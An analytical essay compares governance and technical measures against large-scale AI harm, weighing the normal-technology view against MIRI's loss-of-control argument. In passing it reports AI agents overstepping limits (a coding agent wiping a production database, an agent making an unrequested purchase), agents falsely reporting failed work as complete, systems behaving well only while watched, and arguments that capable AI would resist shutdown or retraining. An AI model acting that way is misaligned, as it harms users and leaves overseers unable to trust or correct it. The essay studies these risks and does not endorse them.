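# Governance or technical measures: which is the main lever against large-scale harm from AI

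## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause large-scale harm, and people who study the danger disagree about how most of that harm would occur. Some think it would come mainly through decisions that people and organisations make about AI. They consider most of those decisions foreseeable, and think laws, regulators, markets and ordinary management can constrain them. Others think people could lose control of the AI systems themselves, and that no court or regulator could correct that afterwards. The two views lead to different advice on where governments and companies should put their money and skilled staff.

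Harm through human decisions has many precedents, most of them modest in scale. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe one in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. People chose that input, bought the tool, and could withdraw it once they saw the results.

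Large-scale harm through loss of control is still hypothetical. The usual scenario involves an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions to complete a task with little human input. Such an agent might copy itself onto computers its developer does not own and keep working there after the developer has tried to shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint research agenda, reports growing evidence for the separate abilities this would take, but current systems still fall short of what a loss of control would require.

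### Who acts, and where the protection sits

People usually describe the choice of remedy as one between governance and technical measures. A governance measure is a rule, duty, incentive or institution that changes what people and organisations do with AI. A technical measure is a change to an AI model, or to the computer system around it, that makes harmful behaviour less likely or less damaging. The model is the trained program that produces the answers. The system around it includes software that gives the model tools, limits its access and records what it does. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a model-level measure because it changes the model itself.

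The choice between governance and technical measures mixes two separate questions. The first is who acts, whether a state, a firm or an engineer. The second is where the protection sits, whether in the model, in the system around it, or in society. Answering one leaves the other open, as a few cases show.

| Measure | Who acts | Where the protection sits |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse requests for malicious software | The developer's engineers | In the model |
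| A law that requires monitoring software on AI agents | The state, then the firm and its engineers | In the system around the model |
| A company's decision to delay a release | The firm's managers | In no software; society gains time |
| A spam filter | The email provider's engineers | In society, where the message arrives |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | The firms that make DNA, sometimes under a state rule | In society, where a weapon-maker would buy materials |

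The monitoring law is a governance measure that relies on a technical one, so it can work only as well as the software does. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) calls the engineering that such rules depend on "technical AI governance". The term covers technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, such as ways to verify where a computer chip is or hardware that resists tampering. The paper also notes that policymakers took up watermarking, the practice of hiding a detectable signal in AI-generated content, while it remained unclear whether existing methods could do what policymakers wanted.

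Delaying a model's release does not change the model. The delay is a governance measure when a company rule requires it, and many large developers now have such rules in writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. If engineers use the delay to repair a fault, the repair is a technical measure, even though the delay gave them time to make it.

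The spam filter is hard to classify because it is a technical measure but changes neither the model that wrote the message nor the system around that model. It is a downstream defence, meaning a protection placed where harm would occur rather than in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against malicious users to be downstream, so although most readers would class them under "governance", they are largely recommending software.

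Other classifications don't use this two-way split. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) has four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. Its governance category starts with measures inside the firm, namely board structure and protections against conflicts of interest, rather than with parliaments or regulators.

Two further terms, resilience and nonproliferation, describe whole policies, and each can combine law and software. Resilience is society's ability to absorb, limit and recover from harm, including harm nobody predicted. Nonproliferation is policy that keeps powerful AI in few hands by restricting who may build, hold or obtain it.

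### Accident, misuse, misalignment, systemic risk, loss of control

One question is enough to pick out each kind of harm.

- Accident: did the system fail to work as its makers designed it to, though nobody meant harm? The sepsis tool belongs here.
- Misuse: did a person who used the system intend harm? A fraudster who has a chatbot write deceptive emails does.
- Misalignment: did the system work, but towards something its developer or user did not intend? Narayanan and Kapoor mention an AI player in a boat-racing game that learned to circle one spot for points and never finished the race.
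- Systemic risk: would the harm remain if every single system worked properly? Falling demand for junior writers, of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds early signs, needs no faulty product.
- Loss of control: has everyone who ought to be able to direct, correct or stop the system lost the ability to do so?

Alignment means making an AI system act as its developer or user intends. Those intentions can conflict, as when a chatbot helps a fraudster against its developer's wishes. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future AI agents with general abilities, could be catastrophic. They argue that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because it would also serve people with bad aims.

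Loss of control is an outcome that accident, misuse or misalignment could cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows that it could happen through people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, or gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the testing organisation Apollo Research, add that ordinary malfunctions could cause loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment. So a loss of control need not be a failure of alignment, and it may begin with a decision that some manager or official could have made differently, which both camps tend to forget when they argue that an event belongs to their side.

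Definitions of loss of control also differ over whether people can recover it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the risk comes from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report also requires "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that its developer could not stop for two days, but could plainly recapture, would meet only the European definition. A bill introduced by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses much looser wording. It lists systems that operate beyond the scope their designers intended, which can happen without anyone losing the ability to switch them off.

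Stix and colleagues respond by grading cases on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, and their example is human extinction. People would disagree much less about whether loss of control has "already happened" if they said which grade they meant.

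"Systemic risk" is even more confusing, because its legal meaning differs from its ordinary one. In finance, the phrase usually refers to the collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures. The test above is close to that, since it concerns harm that arises from interactions among many systems, people and organisations. The EU's AI Act instead uses the phrase for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) applied the Act's definition to 86 academic papers and identified 13 categories, including "control", which covers misaligned and rogue AI. A European official and an economist can therefore agree that systemic risk deserves priority when the official means an escaped agent and the economist means unemployment.

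### The larger source of harm may not be the better place for effort

Knowing where harm comes from is not enough to determine where a given amount of effort would remove the most harm.

A government can sometimes prevent more harm by spending its budget on the smaller source of harm. In an invented example, AI would cause 100 units of expected harm over some period, 80 through human decisions and 20 through loss of control. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together. Spending the whole budget on human decisions would cut harm from that source by 5%, or 4 units. Spending the same sum on loss of control would cut harm from that source by 30%, or 6 units.

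The result is easy to overturn. If human decisions accounted for 90 units and loss of control for 10, with the same percentages, the budget for human decisions would remove 4.5 units and the budget for loss of control would remove 3. Measures aimed at one source can also affect the other. Narayanan and Kapoor expect tougher infrastructure and better cybersecurity to help against misaligned systems as well as criminals. If the budget for human decisions also took 15% off the original 20 units from loss of control, it would remove 7 units in all, compared with 6 for the other option. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. If removing those 6 units also raised the original 80 units from human decisions by 3%, the net reduction would be 3.6 units.

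There are no agreed figures to replace these, and published judgements differ widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has studied the alignment of very capable AI for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* says its research leaders would put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not step in aggressively and soon. Narayanan and Kapoor did not try to quantify probabilities. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the argument "most harm comes from X, so work on X" also needs a premise about how much the work would achieve.

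### Three meanings of "main lever"

If "main lever" means the measure that removes the most harm per unit of effort, the example above is the right way to think about it, and the answer can change as spending grows and the easy gains run out. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) compare measures this way in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Writing after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, they argue that extra investment in AI control would probably achieve more than extra investment in alignment. AI control covers methods for restraining and monitoring an agent whether or not it is aligned. Much of it is technical, but they also want organisational changes so that companies use it.

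"Main lever" can also mean a condition without which nothing else works. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that only governance bodies can efficiently defuse races between developers, especially across borders. If so, safety techniques may go unused because no firm will risk slowing down. Someone who thinks that no restraint will hold a sufficiently capable misaligned system will say that alignment is the necessary condition. Both could be right, in which case there are two main levers in this sense and little point in asking which is bigger.

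A third use of the phrase concerns responsibility, meaning who ought to prevent the harm and who should pay if it occurs. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, but add that this does not mean prevention is a solved problem. A court can correctly assign blame for a failure that no engineer yet knows how to prevent, and a regulator can be the most effective actor even when a company is entirely at fault.

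MIRI proposes a political remedy for a problem it considers technical. It holds that developers cannot reliably give a very capable AI the goals they intend. It therefore calls for a worldwide halt to the development of AI that far exceeds human ability, and for an "off switch" that governments would build by tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced work to a few monitored sites. MIRI does not expect a well-funded emergency programme of alignment research to succeed, partly for "organizational and bureaucratic" reasons. It argues that too few people can tell a sound proposal from a deadly one, and that many have reasons to oversell their own.

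### The main positions

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the normal-technology view that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, which people and institutions can and should keep under control. In their view, this is easier because diffusion, the social process by which a technology comes into wide use, is slow. Later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part and resilience becomes central.

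On the opposing superintelligence view, AI may soon far exceed human ability and escape human control unless it is aligned or its development is halted. MIRI wants a halt. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the idea that control without alignment is enough.

Several writers fit neither camp. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both misaligned AI and the misuse of aligned AI severe risks, and regard good governance as essential for containing misuse. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats alignment as a useful but incomplete form of risk control that should complement political and institutional measures. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) argues that the idea of a rogue superintelligence is self-contradictory because a truly general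 intelligence would question an absurd instruction, but accepts that today's systems are dangerous because they don't question such instructions.

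## The argument that people and institutions decide how much power AI gets

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They were describing a worldview and did not try to answer every counterargument, so they never laid their case out as a numbered proof. Laid out that way, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, and not when someone develops it. Invention, application, adoption and diffusion each have their own speed limit.
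2. What matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and not intelligence.
3. Growing capability leads to loss of control in two steps. Capability has to bring power, and power has to bring loss of control. People can block the first step.
4. AI systems must prove themselves in low-stakes work before anyone gives them high-stakes work.
5. So control stays with people and organisations.

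Someone can accept the argument about speed and still reject the one about control, as Narayanan and Kapoor say in a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They make an economic argument that better models will not remove the obstacles to diffusion, and a safety argument that people can control AI without aligning it, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Slow diffusion gives institutions time to set up controls but doesn't guarantee that they will use that time. A world that adopts AI slowly could still lose control of a few systems in a few places.

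### How quickly people take up AI

In this scheme, invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and application turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion can also require new company structures, social norms and laws.

The main historical evidence is electrification. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Paul A. David, who found that the productivity gains took decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who installed electric power saw little benefit until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised work and whom they hired and trained.

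Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow the adoption of AI further where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They explain that developers find it harder to catch faults in more complex models before release, and give the Epic sepsis tool, used in hospitals, as an example. They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took them more than two decades because every round on real roads had to be safe.

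By their figures, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Many more people use AI now, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn against counting everyone who has access to it. In the guide, they report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. This resembles early electrification, when factories had electricity but had not yet been rebuilt around it. Use of the thinking models rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. So the product's design caused some of the delay, and the developer could remove that part quickly.

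Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Revenue can grow this fast with little change in the number of users if the heaviest users buy far more. One plausible reading is that some firms now use AI intensively while most still use it lightly.

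Averages may be the wrong measure for judging the speed premise. If the danger comes from a few fast adopters, the slowness of the typical firm offers little protection. The fastest adopters are the AI developers, who can use a new model for AI research without waiting for a hospital to reorganise or a legislature to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because the results still have to be put to use in the same slow-moving world before they help or harm anyone. Many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if "recursive self-improvement" happens, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster still.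 Capability growth therefore matters more to their case than the main text of either essay suggests.

### How quickly capability is growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has models attempt them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts.

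Horizons have grown faster than even well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours at the optimistic end. The record then was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months later, scored about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The measurements were also becoming less reliable by then. METR had so few very long tasks that the 95% confidence interval for the successor ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

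In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated measure that includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year.

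However, equal increases in time horizon can reflect unequal gains in skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it has little bearing on the recent growth, which took place far above 30 minutes.

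A larger doubt is whether AI's gains extend to work that is hard to check. Developers can train a model by trial and error on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. They find this harder where success is vague or slow to appear. METR's update included a few such tasks, with results described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration since developers released the first "reasoning" models in 2024, but also warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to check.

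AI companies' internal results also fall short of the trend lines. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At a stricter standard of 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

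METR has also tried to measure recursive self-improvement more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

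Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Much of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

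The AI Futures Project nonetheless now thinks that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had described AI taking over AI research within about two years, but its forecasters had moved to later dates before this update. They interpret METR's figures as meaning that AI by itself makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate. The same calculation with the 1.4 figure gives only about 1.3.

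Narayanan and Kapoor belong to a group that ran a very different test. Its project, CRUX, evaluates AI on long, messy tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a CRUX test of whether agents could do research from start to finish. The test used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

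They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed research directions much like the human authors' own, but they lacked judgement. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers told them their papers were not good enough, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Each stopped with more than half the money unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when the experiment was repeated on one of the papers.

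Two papers is a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. The test also comes from people with a stake in the debate, although Kirgis and colleagues released most of the material for others to judge.

The rejections and METR's estimate can both be right. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that engineering takes up 70% of a research team's time and judgement takes up 30%. If AI did all the engineering instantly, the team would work at most about 3.3 times as fast, because the judgement would still take as long as before. That limit leaves room for a doubling of speed but not for an intelligence explosion. However, it applies only as long as AI judgement stays poor. Lifland and colleagues base one of their forecasts on a straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", but a single round of CRUX measures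 performance at only one point and can't show a trend. Repeating the test on newer models, as its designers plan to, would provide better evidence about speed than any argument from electricity.

### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with how much power an AI has, and would not worry about a very capable AI in itself. They think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate, because nobody can rank different species on a single scale of it, let alone machines. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools have given them the power to change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who have its help.

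Comparing AI with people who use AI is too convenient, because every improvement in the AI also helps the human side, which therefore can't lose. The comparison is informative only if the people still contribute, and in chess they hardly do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a player paired with a chess program can do little better than defer to it, but they treat chess as a rare case in which speed of calculation decides the outcome.

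Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This result is harder to explain away, because it's difficult to believe that only slow calculation had held mathematicians up since 1859.

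The normal-technology view's best answer is that the proof gave Claude no power. A person took up the problem and released the result, and the model gained no money, access or authority from it. That seems right, but it means the premise about power supports little by itself, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether people can stop capability from turning into power.

### Blocking the step from capability to power

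Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their reading, people who hold the superintelligence view have given up on keeping power away from highly capable systems, and so rely on alignment to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather focus on keeping power away from these systems than rely on alignment.

Most of the proposed methods come from older branches of engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker halts operations when a measurement passes a preset limit. Designers can also make actions reversible and have simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

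But some capabilities are themselves ways of getting power. An agent that is good at finding flaws in software can get access that nobody gave it. Williams notes that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used programs. The controls meant to keep power from such an agent are also software, so the two steps in the argument begin to merge.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have the same tools and a head start, since they can find and repair flaws in their own systems before anyone exploits them. This is a serious point, and often true of large technology companies, but it is in tension with the premise that institutions adopt AI slowly. Somebody has to install the repairs, and hospitals and town councils that are slow to adopt AI are likely to be slow to adopt defences too.

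An agent could also gain power by persuading someone to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control will be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded, and they made a prediction about whether they will.

### Forecasting and persuasion

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about AI outperforming trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The paper argues that chance plays a large part in both tasks and that skilled people already perform about as well as anyone can.

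Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that they had in mind what trained teams can do with good data and software, which improves as the tools improve, not a biological limit. They also doubt that huge amounts of computation help in forecasting the way they do in chess.

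The prediction that AI will not forecast meaningfully better than human experts has held so far, though it may not hold for long. By mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models were more accurate than the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy, by about 20%. The institute extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters around the middle of 2027. That alone would not refute the prediction. If human experts are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI's progress should flatten out at about their level, and if they aren't, it should continue past them. The result may be only a year or two away.

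The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to this argument. In a controlled study published in 2025, GPT-4 debated people one-on-one and was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time when it could tailor its arguments to the other person. The study doesn't test the prediction directly, because people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate.

In some experiments, people do lose something if they are persuaded. In one that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, an AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Donating is against the donor's self-interest in a narrow financial sense, but people often give willingly, so Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests provide little evidence about whether AI could talk people into something dangerous. By that standard, even an AI that was very good at raising money would not refute their prediction.

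The debate result casts more doubt on their reason for the prediction, which was that skilled people are already near the limit of what persuasion can do. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are far more capable. The phrase "against their own self-interest" also excludes the case that matters most for control. An engineer who gives an agent more access to finish a job before the weekend is acting in his own interest, at least as he sees it, so the agent would not need to talk him into anything that looked like a sacrifice.

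### Whether AI has to earn trust first

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor call this gradual testing "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

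This argument fits medicine well. The guide cites a survey in which most American doctors used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Licensing, professional codes and the threat of lawsuits make doctors careful.

Software companies have been much less patient, and have given agents wide permissions within months of a model's release. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. Those stages shape how a model behaves, so OpenAI was using a new model for high-stakes work. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, does not mention this use.

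The pace of releases makes a good track record hard to build. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after its predecessor and had more than twice the time horizon. A manager who had spent those ten weeks learning how far to trust the old model then had to assess a different one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe in the guide that new AI capabilities now reach users instantly, whereas people who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to learn while connections were slow and expensive. They use this to explain why AI adoption feels so fast. Instant access also removes some of the delay that gradual testing relies on.

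Low-stakes work can also fail to reveal a rare fault. An agent that does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, on average, has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of completing a 1,000-task trial without a disaster. Its owners would probably then promote it. They would learn even less if they relied on the agent's own account. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI research agents, cites an experiment with ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A system that behaved well only while people were watching would defeat the trial altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that possibility as an engineering problem, and catastrophic misalignment in general as speculative.

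They could fairly reply that most of the broad permissions are for software development, where mistakes usually do little damage, and that companies will restrict access once mistakes do more. That may well happen. But access to code, passwords and other companies' systems is power in the sense they mean. The premise works better as a rule that somebody has to enforce than as a description of what organisations do when left alone.

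### Who stays in control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. They prefer audits, and monitoring that calls in a human when something looks wrong, to having a person approve every action. In most settings, they say, such approval either becomes a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor. In their view, market forces should drive most of this supervision, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and regulation should do the rest.

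Businesses tend to fix errors that cost them money. They have less reason to fix errors that cost other people money, or that are so rare that no one has seen one yet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about other people's money, which is why they want regulation. They also admit that a company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would not make up for the damage it had done. And they leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a big omission from an argument about who gets power.

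Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to their kind of scepticism, thinks such arguments show at most that the superintelligence view is wrong about speed and scale, not about direction. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree. They say that they don't know what comes after the world they describe, and that planning for it now would be like trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

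Narayanan and Kapoor have also come to ask more of institutions. In April 2025 they argued that keeping control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues wrote that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". The two statements don't contradict each other, because adapting to AI is a broader task than controlling it. But if the institutions that are supposed to keep control need dramatic change first, slow diffusion is useful mainly because it gives time to change them.

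## The argument that people could lose control of AI systems

Institutions learn mostly from past failures. People who fear a loss of control think AI could cause a failure that leaves nobody able to learn from it. "Loss of control" also covers much smaller failures, so it matters how much control people would lose, and over what.

### How much control, and over what

Stix and colleagues based their three grades on scenarios other people had written. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a cost on. They scored these for severity and for persistence, meaning how hard the harm would be to interrupt.

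The mildest grade, deviation, has already happened. A coding agent wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues don't count such events as loss of control. They set the lower limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

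Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded losses. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The other four are strict losses, and all end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both measures. As a result, their scheme has no place for an agent that does little damage but nobody can remove. This is arguably the most worrying case, because the damage could come later.

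Other definitions of loss of control use different thresholds. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) counts any outside effect that the operator did not authorise and no safeguard stopped, so an edit to the wrong file would qualify. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) bases its definition on whether developers can still reliably predict or steer a system, so they could lose control of one that has not yet done anything wrong.

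Losing control of one system is also different from losing control of AI in general. If a single agent escapes its developer's control, the developer, the cloud companies and the police can still act against it. People would lose control of AI in general if nobody could halt its development or manage without it. This could happen gradually, without any system escaping. MIRI worries about both. It warns that shutting down advanced AI will become harder as economies come to depend on it, and that if a cautious developer stops, less cautious ones can still continue. But its central argument is that one sufficiently capable system could take control from everybody.

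MIRI argues in *The Problem* (2025) that people could lose control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The argument has four premises: AI will not stop at human ability, superintelligent AI will pursue goals, those goals will be the wrong ones, and the result will be lethal.

### No ceiling at human ability

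MIRI observes that once computers can do a task, they rarely stay near the human level for long. In Go, programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of practice, without seeing any human games. AI also has hardware advantages. Transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire, and developers can add computing power by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain.

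Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objects to the idea of intelligence behind this premise. He and Scott Alexander argued about it in open letters and essays in autumn 2026. Pinker says that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

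Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, and that his argument depends only on more improvements of the same kind. He adds that skills have improved together, with the models that translate best also writing the best sonnets and making the best forecasts, often without special training. He reminds Pinker that Pinker has doubted further progress at each stage since 2019.

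The evidence so far favours Alexander. His point about skills improving together is less secure, since the agents in the CRUX experiment did all the engineering of a research project and still lacked judgement. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, and MIRI partly concedes it. MIRI imagines, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, and says they would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week. In fact, they would get about two hundred years of thinking. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of the time in some field, even infinitely fast thinking would speed that field up only tenfold. A tenfold increase in the speed of weapons research would still be alarming, so the objection weakens the premise without refuting it.

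Newport raises a different objection in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. That could be true even if there is no ceiling, in which case the danger would come later or from someone else.

### Goal-directed behaviour

MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean that a system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, and does not claim that machines have desires. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win and changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it. MIRI argues that long, difficult tasks in the real world require the same persistence, and that companies train for it because it is useful.

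According to this argument, the danger comes from a system's persistence in pursuing its goals. Almost any goal is harder for a system to reach if people switch it off, retrain it or deprive it of resources. A capable enough planner would therefore resist all three, even without a survival instinct.

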